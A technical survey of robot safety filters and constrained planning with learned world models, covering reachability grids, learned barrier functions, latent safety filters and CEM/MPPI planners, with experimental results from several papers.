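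Their theorem adds the 10% of errors that the cap may exclude to the adaptive bound. With their simulation settings (α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05) and 100 steps, the permitted share of misses is

0.2 + 0.1 + 0.85/5 = 0.47

With probability at least 95%, the error leaves the ball in no more than 47% of the steps. Because only an excess of misses matters here, a tighter calculation lowers this bound to 35%. Over a very long run, the bound approaches 30%. The settings for the real robot arm give a bound of 62%, with probability 75%, over 100 steps, which take less than seven seconds at 15 steps a second. The actual miss rate may be much lower than these upper limits.

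### From a bounded error to a safe machine

A limit on how often prediction errors exceed a threshold is a guarantee about one component, not a guarantee that the machine will not crash. A cart in the middle of its track can go through many large errors without crashing, while one at 9.9 m may crash after the first. Accurate predictions do not ensure safety either, because the cart may already be outside the safe set.

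A guarantee for the whole system requires a planner that meets the constraints for every error within the threshold. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe such a guarantee for a car and a pedestrian who does not react to it. The threshold covers the largest prediction error over the whole path, and the planner keeps the car a safe distance from every pedestrian path within that threshold of the prediction. If the planner can find such a plan, the car avoids the pedestrian with the chosen probability.

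SLS² also relies on a classifier, which is calibrated so that a new rule-breaking image, drawn in the same way as the calibration images, will probably receive a low score. But the planner minimizes its objective over plans whose states score high enough, rather than drawing states at random, so it may settle on rule-breaking states that the classifier wrongly accepts. The theorem about the tube therefore does not by itself give the probability that the real rope clears the bump.

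The adaptive filters offer weaker guarantees or none. Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee. Huriot and colleagues propose ACoFi, a filter that adapts its threshold to errors in a learned safety value. They prove a long-run limit on how often the task controller's actions lead to states with too low a value, which they call a soft guarantee. The machine can still crash without exceeding that limit if the learned function gives a dangerous state a high value.

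## The cost of computing safe sets in many dimensions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set by storing a safety value for every point on a grid of states, so the memory it needs grows with the number of state variables. The cart has two state variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable holds 10,000 values. A machine with six state variables needs a trillion values, which fill 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, usually has twelve state variables (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation), so its grid would have 10²⁴ points.

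Engineers call this growth the *curse of dimensionality*. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* as the method's main challenge. The ways around it work only for some kinds of model, find only part of the safe set, or replace the proof with statistics or test results.

### The largest grids

In one of the largest published calculations, *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) solved a problem with six state variables, for an underwater vehicle in waves. The grid had 25 points per variable, or 244 million in total, and the calculation took 24 hours on a desktop processor. A grid with 100 points per variable would have 4,096 times as many points and take over 11 years at the same speed per point. The actual time would be longer, because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. Bui and colleagues consider six variables the practical limit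 for a personal computer with 32 GB of memory, and Hsu and colleagues give the same limit for the method in general.

Work from 2026 stays within that limit. Wang and colleagues used 159 million points for their race car's five state variables, with between 13 and 122 points per variable. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) made small problems much faster to solve. On one workstation graphics processor, they solved a four-variable pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable. With 51 points per variable it took 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times as long as a controller running 30 times a second has for each step. This speed could let a filter recompute the safe set during operation, for instance when the cart's rails get wet. Weekly and Bayen leave testing such a filter to future work and stress that the exponential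 growth is unchanged.

A finer grid brings the stored values closer to the true ones, but *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that some existing algorithms may classify unsafe states as safe at a finite resolution. It proposes a method that can err only by classifying safe states as unsafe, whatever the resolution.

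### Using the structure of the model

Suppose two carts run on separate tracks. Together they have four state variables, so a joint grid with 100 points per variable would need 100 million points. But each cart's brakes affect only that cart, and the pair is safe exactly when both carts are, so two grids of 10,000 points give the same answer. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) shows how to reconstruct the full solution exactly from such parts. A quadrotor's state variables can't be fully separated this way, because it has to tilt to move sideways.

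Where the parts do interact, engineers can treat one part's influence on another as a bounded disturbance. If the two carts share an air supply, and braking one can weaken the other's brakes by up to 25%, each cart can use the smaller safe set for wet rails, p + v²/3 ≤ 10. The calculation stays small, but each cart then allows for weakened brakes even when the other is standing still.

*A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) points out that other methods scale better but require linear or affine dynamics. In such a model, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action, plus a constant. This turns ellipsoids of states into ellipsoids and polytopes (shapes with flat faces) into polytopes, so a computer can track a whole set of states by updating the description of its shape.

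An ellipsoid in twelve dimensions takes only 90 numbers to describe. But the safe set is rarely an ellipsoid, and the ellipse in the pendulum simulation covered only a small part of the allowed set. Polytopes can fit more closely. The cart's model is linear, and its safe set contains a polygon with corners at 10 m and 0 m/s, 9.75 m and 1 m/s, 9 m and 2 m/s, and so on. This polygon is control-invariant for half-second steps and leaves out at most 6 cm of track. But polytopes become unwieldy as dimensions are added, and even a box has 4,096 corners in twelve dimensions.

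For a nonlinear system, the proof also needs a bound on the linear model's error. Weekly and Bayen describe conservative methods that assume the worst case for this error and compute the safety value only at the states of interest, without a grid.

*Sum-of-squares* methods look for a barrier function among polynomials. The barrier condition then requires certain polynomials never to be negative, which is hard to check directly. Writing each one as a sum of squares is enough to prove this. For example, v² − 2v + 2 equals (v − 1)² + 1, so it can't be negative. Convex optimisation can search for such a form. With twelve variables, the search involves a 91 × 91 matrix for a polynomial of degree four and a 1,820 × 1,820 matrix for degree eight.

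A successful search proves the condition for every state in the set. But the search requires dynamics that are polynomial, or close to a polynomial with a known error, and a low-degree polynomial may describe only a small safe set. Hsu and colleagues observe that existing methods for constructing barrier functions tend to work only for restricted classes of systems and scale poorly to complex robots.

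A predictive safety filter avoids the problem because it needs only a small terminal set, such as the states in which a drone hovers at rest. With four rotor commands and a horizon of 20 steps, its search for a backup plan has 80 unknowns. However, the filter must repeat the search at every step, and it rules out states from which the drone would need longer than the horizon to stop.

### Neural networks in place of the grid

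*DeepReach*, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin presented in 2021, trains a neural network to compute a safety value from a state and a time. In continuous time, the reachability equation relates the value's change over time to its slope in each state variable. Training adjusts the network to reduce its error in satisfying this equation at randomly chosen states. Memory use depends on the size of the network rather than the size of a grid.

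The drawback is that the trained network's error is often difficult to quantify when the equation has no known solution to compare with, as *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) notes. Even a small error can matter, because it can flip the sign of a state's value, which determines whether the state counts as safe.

Later work checks the network by simulation. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) considers only the states whose learned value exceeds some margin, and certifies that at most 1% of them lead to a violation under the learned controller. The chance that the certificate is wrong is at most one in ten billion. If every simulated run is safe, about 2,300 runs are enough for a given margin, because a set with a failure rate above 1% would almost never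 produce that many safe runs in a row. The required number of runs is the same for two state variables as for eighty.

Feng and colleagues tested three methods on a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables that had to fly through a gate:

- A reinforcement-learning method rated 68% of all states as safe, but its controller failed in every run.
- A newer version of DeepReach rated 2.1% as safe, and the check could not certify any part of that set.
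- Their own method rated 3.7% as safe, and the certified set covered 3.65% of all states.

The method works backwards from the end of the task in short time intervals and compares the values of possible next states instead of computing gradients. It certifies only a small share of random starting states, mainly because gravity makes most of them break a speed limit whatever the controller does.

A certified set can still contain states that lead to failure. In another experiment, two cars had to pass each other at a bottleneck, a problem with ten state variables. From typical starting positions, 286 of 100,000 runs failed, and the set still passed the 1% test. The 1% limit is an average over randomly drawn states, so a task controller that keeps steering towards the few that lead to failure may fail much more often.

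With 80 state variables, Feng and colleagues' method labelled about 2% of unsafe states as safe. They could measure this error because the test system splits into independent parts and has a known solution, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on large systems whose parts interact. *Contract2Reach* (2026), a newer neural solver, approximates the safe set's boundary more accurately than DeepReach-type methods but labels unsafe states as safe about as often.

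### Barrier functions learned from data

A neural network can also represent a control barrier function. Training tests the barrier condition only at sampled states, but the safety theorem requires the condition to hold at every state in the set, so the trained network must then be checked over the whole set.

One approach uses a solver to search for a state where the condition fails. In a common type of network, each neuron is either active or inactive, so 100 neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network. Another approach tests a grid of states and uses a Lipschitz constant to show that the condition can't fail between them. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of variables, and ten points for each of twelve variables already require a trillion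 tests.

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn a barrier function B entirely from recordings, for machines whose dynamics are unknown. Each recording contains a state x, the action taken and the next state x′. Training moves B(x) towards

(1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·min{ l(x), B(x′) }

where l is the safety margin and γ is slightly below 1. The formula resembles the reachability equation but omits the search for the best action, because the recordings do not show what untried actions would do.

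If training averaged the recorded outcomes, careless driving would make the barrier too pessimistic. Suppose the cart is recorded many times at 5 m and 4 m/s. In half of the recordings it brakes in time, and in the other half it coasts until it can no longer stop. The state is safe because braking works, but the average outcome is poor. V-OCBF therefore penalises underestimates of B more heavily than overestimates, which pulls B towards the best recorded outcomes. If no driver ever braked fully, B will still rate states as unsafe when only full braking could save them.

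The filter itself needs a dynamics model to calculate how an action changes B, and V-OCBF learns one from the same recordings. In a simulation with three state variables, a vehicle had to avoid an obstacle. A controller that imitated the recordings was safe in 49% of episodes on its own and in 98.3% with the filter. Giving the filter the true dynamics raised this to 99.5%. A variant that also used the learned dynamics to train the barrier was safe in 94.6% of episodes. Tayal and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the model predicting the results of actions outside the data.

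V-OCBF also had the fewest violations on simulated robots with speed limits, including two-legged and four-legged ones. The theorem behind V-OCBF assumes an exact barrier and exact derivatives, and Tayal and colleagues state that the learned barrier "is not a formally verified certificate".

### Safety filters that work from images

Every method so far needs a formula for the safety margin. Nobody can write one for a robot arm that must not spill an open bag of sweets. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace the formula with labelled images. They build a *latent safety filter* as follows:

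1. They train a world model on recorded images and actions.
2. People label the images that show a failure, such as sweets on the table. A classifier learns to give the latent states of those images a negative margin and all others a positive one.
3. Reinforcement learning solves the reachability equation inside the world model. Starting from recorded images, it tries out actions on predicted latent states and learns two things: a safety value for each latent state, and a fallback controller that keeps this value high. This step causes no real spills.
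4. During operation, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would produce. If its value is above a small threshold, the action passes. Otherwise the fallback controller acts.

In one simulation, the latent state has 544 numbers. A grid with even two points for each number would need more than 10¹⁶³ values.

Nakamura and colleagues compared the method with an exact answer on a simulated car with three state variables. The filter received only images and the car's heading. It wrongly rated 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The learned fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where the exact controller stays safe.

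In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The arm could touch and tilt the neighbouring blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one failure, the learned value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a toppled block from 36% to 20%, and the arm lifted its block in the other 80%.

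In a test on a real robot arm, the world model was trained on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which were demonstrations that ended in a spill. A deliberately poor controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet spilled. The filter did not interfere with a good controller.

These results show that the method can reduce failures that are not defined by a formula, but the remaining failure rates are high for a safety system. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the learned value may all be wrong. The filter can only prevent outcomes that the world model can predict, so the training data must include some failures. Simulations inside the world model cannot establish how often the real arm will spill. To show with 95% confidence that it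 spills in less than 1% of runs, an engineer would need about 300 real runs without a spill.

### Gradual corrections in latent space

The latent filter either passes an action unchanged or replaces it completely, so a robot may stay safe without finishing its task. A control barrier function would allow smaller corrections, but *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) found that the learned safety values are unsuitable for this. The classifier's output jumps at the edge of failure and is nearly flat elsewhere. The values inherit this shape, so the filter can't distinguish a slightly risky action from a safe one until failure is close. The values are also unreliable for the task controller's actions, because training mostly samples actions from the fallback controller.

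*LatentCBF*, the method in the same paper, changes the training in two ways. It penalises the classifier for steep slopes, so that the margin falls gradually between safe and failed examples. It also takes half of the training runs from a task controller. During operation, the filter scores thousands of possible actions in about 10 milliseconds. Among those that do not lower the safety value too fast, it picks the one closest to the proposed action.

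The real arm again had to lift a bag of sweets, in 20 runs from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Safe but did not lift the bag | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to the fallback controller | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Runs that would otherwise have ended in spills stalled with the switching filter, but most ended in successful lifts with LatentCBF. With no spills in 60 runs, the true spill rate under these conditions could still be as high as 5%. LatentCBF lacks a formal guarantee for the same reasons as the earlier filter.

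### The guarantee left at each scale

| Size of the problem | Method | Guarantee if the model is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about six state variables | Grid | The largest safe set, up to grid error |
| More, if the machine splits into independent parts | A grid for each part | The same |
| More, if the model is linear or polynomial | Ellipsoids, polytopes or sums of squares | Proof for a smaller safe set |
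| More, if the planner is fast enough | Small terminal set and online planning | Proof for states from which the planner finds a path |
| 10 and 13 state variables in the tests above | Neural reachability with a sampling check | A limit on the average failure rate |
| 544 to about 100,000 latent numbers | Latent safety filters | None, only test results |

Designers have some control over the size of a latent state. SLS², which plans from camera images with calibrated error bounds, uses latent states of only 10 or 24 numbers in its tasks with safety constraints, which is small enough for tube MPC. But a smaller latent state can leave out information that matters for safety. If the encoder maps an intact bag and a torn one to the same latent state, no calculation on that state can distinguish them.

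## Experiments on planners that solve the constrained problem only approximately

Recursive feasibility guarantees that a permitted plan exists, but the computer still has to find it. Standard solvers do this reliably if the model is linear and the costs and constraints are convex. Obstacles and nonlinear dynamics make the problem nonconvex. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that, for nonconvex problems, derivative-based solvers generally converge to a local optimum, so they need a good initial plan.

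### Why a solver can miss a permitted plan

Suppose a robot has to drive around a long wall. The left end is open, but a machine blocks the right end. If the solver starts from a plan that goes right and adjusts it in small steps, it stops when no small change reduces the path's overlap with the machine. The resulting plan still ends in a collision, although a permitted plan exists on the left.

Stopping the solver early can also leave the predicted states inconsistent with the actions, because many solvers treat both as unknowns that need not agree until the solver finishes. A half-finished solution for the cart might pair a predicted stop at 9 m with braking that would actually stop it at 10.5 m. Fast machines often can't wait for the solver to finish. In real-time iteration, a widely used scheme, the solver makes only one improvement per control step.

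*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) measures how much the starting plan matters. A simulated robot had to reach goals without touching hazards, and the first contact ended the episode. The planner replaced the learned world model with a linear approximation around the current plan, solved the resulting convex problem, and repeated this up to 40 times. The linearised constraints can contradict each other even when the original problem has a solution, so the planner could violate them for a penalty. When the planner started only from its own previous plan, 58% of episodes ended in a violation, compared with 21% when it could also start from a plan found by random sampling.

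In the classical repair, from the textbook by Rawlings and colleagues, the planner keeps the shifted remainder of its last plan unless it finds a permitted plan with an equal or lower cost. In the earlier cart example, the shifted plan had a cost of 13.5, so the planner could accept any permitted plan with a cost of 13.5 or less and the cart would still reach the loading point. After a strong gust, however, the old plan may no longer be permitted, and the solver may have to find a new one from scratch.

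### How CEM and MPPI search

Planners that use latent world models often sample plans instead of following derivatives. The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) works as follows:

1. Draw several hundred action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, which has a mean and a spread for each action.
2. Use the model to predict the outcome of each sequence, and calculate its cost.
3. Keep the cheapest tenth or so, called the *elites*.
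4. Move the mean and spread of the distribution to those of the elites.
5. Repeat, often for 10 to 30 rounds, and return the final mean or the best sequence.

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) computes the new plan as a weighted average of all the sampled sequences, giving more weight to those with lower cost. A sequence with cost J gets a weight proportional to exp(−(J − J_min)/λ), where J_min is the lowest cost in the batch and λ sets how sharply the weights fall as cost rises. With λ = 1, three sequences with costs of 10, 11 and 15 receive weights of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%.

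Averaging the best plans can break a constraint. If half of them pass a post on the left and half on the right, their mean runs into the post. The samplers in Younger's tests therefore checked the mean and used the best single plan if the mean broke a constraint.

According to Reiter and colleagues, basic sampling planners can handle state limits only by penalising violations or rejecting samples that contain them. Rejection works poorly when permitted plans are rare. If one random plan in a thousand is permitted, a batch of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. That result could mean either that no permitted plan exists or that the planner drew too few samples.

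### Repairs for constraints

*BC-MPPI* (Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each MPPI weight by the estimated probability that the plan meets the constraints. The estimate comes from a Bayesian neural network that was trained on 1,000 simulated flights and predicts a mean and an uncertainty. In simulation, a drone had to fly past 3 to 15 obstacles to reach a target. MPPI with only a fixed penalty of 1,000 never reached the target, and its collisions increased with the number of obstacles. In the hardest scenes, BC-MPPI also had fewer collisions than a version that rejected bad samples. The comparison included only one penalty size, so it is weak evidence about penalties in general. The network explained 8% of the variation in held-out data, so its probabilities are too unreliable to support a numerical safety guarantee.

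The exact-penalty theorem requires a large enough penalty weight, but the weight needed changes with the state. *SIT-LMPC* (2026), by Zang, Amine and colleagues, therefore tries many weights at every step. It samples one batch of action sequences and computes a separate MPPI average for each weight, which gives one plan per weight. It discards the plans whose predicted states break a constraint and uses the remaining plan with the lowest objective value. If no plans remain, it uses the one with the smallest violation.

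Zang and colleagues tested this on a simulated race car that learned from its earlier laps. The car stayed on the track throughout five runs of 150 laps. Fixing the penalty made the car unsafe when the penalty was low and slower when it was high. An earlier CEM method with a fixed high penalty frequently crashed. Zang and colleagues attribute this mainly to its choice of the single best-scoring sample, which may pass so close to the edge of the track that a little noise pushes the car over it. On a real car at one-fifth scale, SIT-LMPC raised the average speed by 75% to 3.5 m/s and remained safe, while the CEM method kept crashing. These results don't prove that the method is safe, because the terminal set includes all states between those from successful laps, and for a nonlinear car the states in between need not be safe.

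Sometimes no plan can meet every constraint and still complete the task. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins et al., 2026) addresses this with TierCEM, which filters the samples by one constraint at a time, starting with the most important. If a filter would remove every remaining sample, TierCEM instead selects the samples from the previous stage that violate that constraint least. It therefore can't sacrifice a more important constraint to satisfy a less important one.

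In Roldan Sanchez and colleagues' first simulation, an obstacle blocked a lane, so the agent could reach the goal only by leaving the lane or crossing the obstacle. TierCEM reached the goal in all 40 runs and broke only the less important rule. CEM with equal penalty weights also reached the goal every time, but broke the more important rule in 31 runs. CEM matched TierCEM with a weight ratio of 25 to 1, though the right ratio differed between tasks. In all these runs, TierCEM ranked progress towards the goal above both safety rules. When the researchers ranked progress last, the agent stopped and broke neither rule, which is what two hard constraints would require.

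Ranking constraints by priority does not remove the need for a safe set either. In a version of the experiment with momentum, the agent started 1.60 units from the obstacle but needed 1.67 units to stop at its starting speed, and TierCEM violated even its highest-priority constraint.

### When more search makes plans worse

With a learned model, more samples and more rounds bring a planner closer to the plan with the lowest *predicted* cost, which may not be the best plan. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) examines this difference and compares such plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make a neural network give wrong outputs.

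Tian and colleagues' main case was the Wall task of DINO-WM, a world model that predicts in the feature space of a pretrained image encoder. In this task, an agent must go through a door to reach a position in another room. CEM drew 300 sequences of 25 actions in each of 30 rounds. After every round, they ran the current plan in the simulator from the same starting point. Across 148 problems, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and then fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. With 60 rounds, success fell to 28%.

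This happens because CEM keeps plans with low predicted costs, which include both plans that work and plans whose costs the model underestimates. After 10 rounds on Wall, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. After 20 rounds, 44% did, so CEM was choosing mostly on model error.

Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved:

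| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems lost by the final plan | Final success | Final success with the round-trip check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
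| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |

The other six combinations lost at most 8%, and two of them lost nothing. The problem is therefore common but not universal.

On Wall with DINO-WM, much of the effect came from faulty training data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions, so the model underestimated how far an action would move it. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, CEM lost only 5% of the problems it had solved, and final success rose to 82%. The fault had not been visible in the model's validation error.

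Limiting the search to actions within the range of the training data reduced the losses on Wall from 52% to 37%. The losses on Cube stayed at 16%, because the harmful plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

The bad plans also could not be reliably identified from the model's predictions. Given one plan that fails and one that succeeds, random guessing picks out the failure 50% of the time. Choosing the plan with the higher predicted cost was right 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube. The best of several measures of how unusual the predicted states were was right 56% and 63% of the time. This is unsurprising, since CEM had already selected both kinds of plan for predictions that ended near the goal.

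### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' repair tests whether the planned actions fit the predicted states. They train a small network on recorded data to estimate which actions led from one state to the next. During planning, they apply it to the predicted states and add any mismatch between its estimates and the planned actions to the cost. The mismatch is large if, for example, a plan contains large movements but the model predicts that the agent will hardly move.

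These world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sequences of five actions lead to the same state. For example, moving 2 units and then 0 ends in the same place as moving 1 unit twice. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. On a task with two rooms, it explained 96% of the variation in these sums, while a network trained to estimate the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

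The check raised final success in all seven combinations in the table, significantly in five. Where Tian and colleagues measured planning time, the check added between 0.2% and 3.1%. It also did better on Wall than stopping CEM at its best round (56%) or penalising disagreement among five world models (61%). It did not significantly raise success in the combinations that lost few problems, and in one of them success fell from 67% to 52%.

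Replanning also reduces the problem, because the agent can recover from a bad plan unless that plan has already caused a crash. On Wall, CEM reached 88% success by its second plan without the check and 89% with it, though each search in this test stopped after 10 rounds. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

### World models as judges of plans

A learned dynamics model may be more useful for choosing among plans than for generating them. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CriticJEPA* on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The original planner adjusted the actions by gradient descent on the predicted cost. The first 10 steps reduced the true distance to the goal, measured in latent space, from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps, the true distance was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling.

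Liu and colleagues then gave the model sets of eight plans from the same starting state and ran every plan in the simulator. The model picked the best plan 12.0% of the time when the plans came from long gradient searches, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. It picked the best one 27% of the time with action sequences from the training data, and 22% of the time with plans from a network that had learned to propose actions for a given goal.

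CriticJEPA uses such a network to propose plans and the unchanged world model to choose among them. In the maze, success rose from 67.6% with the original planner to 78.7%. Adding five small gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the proposal, raised it to 89.1% with about a twenty-sixth of the original planner's computation. Some of the gain comes from the proposals themselves. On the cube tasks, a single proposal succeeded every time, so choosing among several could not improve the success rate.

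### Whether guardrail costs fail in the same way

Tian et al. and Liu et al. measured progress towards a goal, not compliance with a safety rule. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) separates hazards that a guardrail cost omits from hazards that it includes but underestimates because the prediction is wrong. The cost can also be wrong when the prediction is correct. In an example from *CARE-WM* (2026), a plan that ends far from the goal is closer to it in latent space than a plan that ends beside the goal.

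*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) attributes the harm from model errors to plans whose predicted cost is below their true cost. Search is likely to find such plans, because a planner that minimises the sum of task and guardrail costs favours them whichever term is too low. In one of the failed Wall plans, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. A guardrail evaluated on that prediction would have checked positions that the agent never occupied.

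But the search doesn't put equal pressure on the two costs. Every reduction in the goal cost improves a plan, whereas a typical guardrail cost is zero for any plan that stays clear of the hazard and can't fall further. Errors in the guardrail cost matter most when the task rewards going close to the limit. If the cart's loading point is at 5 m, a plan that might hit the wall offers little benefit. If it is at 9 m and arriving early lowers the cost, the lowest-cost plans brake late, and the model may wrongly predict that some of them will stop in time.

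It also matters whether an error makes the agent too cautious or leads it to violate constraints. In a small simulation by Roldan Sanchez and colleagues, random noise in the constraint values made the agent so cautious that it never reached its destination. When the constraint values were exact but the dynamics model used the wrong speed, the agent reached its destination but violated the constraints in three of five runs.

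Direct tests of learned constraints give mixed results. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues also ran TierCEM on DINO-WM in a pushing task where the agent could obey both rules and still succeed. Applying the rules in all 30 rounds of CEM cut the rate of real violations from 41.0% to 20.9% for the edge of the workspace, but only from 12.0% to 9.6% for an obstacle. The test does not show how many of the remaining violations came from wrong predictions and how many from a failure to find a permitted plan. In the Cube test of SLS² described earlier, a learned constraint was likewise violated in most runs when the planner made no allowance for prediction error.

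Younger's experiment separates the two causes. The planners had to keep a learned estimate of the distance to the nearest hazard above a safety margin of 0.1 m or more. For each planner, 93% to 98% of violations came within ten steps of a plan that the model had predicted would break the constraint. Violations followed about once in 2,000 steps after a plan predicted to meet the constraint, and once in 30 after a plan predicted to break it. In most cases, then, the model's prediction was right and the planner had not found a better plan.

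More search may still have done some harm. When Younger gave CEM and MPPI 128 times as many samples, violations without such a warning rose from 11 to 20 in 1,440 episodes, though this difference could be due to chance. The conditions also favoured the constraint, because the robot measured its distance to hazards directly and replanned at every step, so errors had little time to build up.

A larger margin does not always reduce violations. On the easier of Younger's two tasks, increasing it from zero to 0.5 m cut the share of episodes with a violation from 57% to 7%. On the harder task, which had more hazards, the share fell from 37% to 13% at margins of 0.1 and 0.2 m, then rose to 43% at 0.5 m, where the planner more often found no permitted plan nearby. When this happened, the planner still carried out its best plan because it had no fallback controller. Younger proposes using the failure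 to find a permitted plan as a warning that triggers one, which would help only if the robot could still avoid the hazard at that point.

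## Experiments on learned safety filters outside their training data

Unlike Younger's planner, a latent safety filter has a fallback controller, but it learns both that controller and the safety value that triggers it inside a world model. Since 2025, several groups have tested such filters in conditions that the training data did not cover. The filters failed for four reasons: the world model predicted safe outcomes where it had no data, its uncertainty estimate stayed low when it was wrong, the safety value repeated the model's errors, and the filter pushed the robot into states that its task controller had not been trained on.

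### Safe futures where the model has no data

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates the first problem with a simulated car that had to avoid two areas. The training data did not show what happens when the car enters one of them. When the world model simulated a drive into that area, it predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe position outside it. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat the area as safe.

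The predicted position looked ordinary, so a check for unusual predicted states would miss the error. In a related test with a car, the training data contained 1,000 recordings of safe driving and none of the forbidden region. A filter that checked only whether the predicted state resembled the training data recognised 56% of the unsafe states, while one that also considered the previous state and the action recognised 87%.

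Seo and colleagues' own filter, UNISafe, recognised 95%. It works as follows:

1. A neural ensemble predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.
2. A formula measures how much the networks disagree, leaving out the random noise that each of them expects.
3. The filter treats any transition with too much disagreement as a failure, just like a collision. Its fallback controller therefore also learns to steer back towards familiar states.

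Conformal prediction sets the disagreement threshold from held-out recordings. It limits false alarms by ensuring that few familiar transitions exceed the threshold, but it does not limit the share of unfamiliar transitions that fall below it. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3 in the car test, the filter recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

Their largest test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings of the task controller, some safe and some not. Each method then ran from 1,000 random starting positions:

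| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Steps on which the filter acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Plain filter with pessimistic training (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with noise counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it intervened on five times as many steps as the plain filter. COMBO, a general method for making learned values more pessimistic, intervened on more than half of the steps but prevented no failures overall. Seo and colleagues attribute the plain filter's failures to overestimating the safety of unfamiliar actions, including those its own fallback controller proposed.

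Seo and colleagues also tested the filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga, by replaying 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the plain filter. However, UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state and that no unknown disturbance occurs. Seo and colleagues also warn that predictions can be wrong even for familiar transitions.

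### Low uncertainty while the model is wrong

Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car at a fixed speed, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score barely changed when the car entered the zone and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the score across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

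The score depends only on the current latent state and the proposed action. The networks were trained on the same positions at normal speed, so they all made the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal's adaptive filter instead compares each prediction with the next observation. The prediction error jumped at the edge of the zone, and the filter steered the car away in time. The comparison between the two methods covers a single drive, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't provide a failure rate.

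Cao and Bansal next tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They first ran the filters under the training conditions, with no errors added to the model's own, and their filter had the fewest failures. They then disturbed the model by changing the length of its time step or by feeding it images that were up to four steps old. Under these disturbances UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished because it kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar and handing control to the fallback controller. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate, although it too left more runs unfinished than under the training conditions.

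Ensemble disagreement was therefore too low in the car test and too high in the vase test. A looser threshold might have reduced the stalling, but it would also have allowed more unfamiliar transitions.

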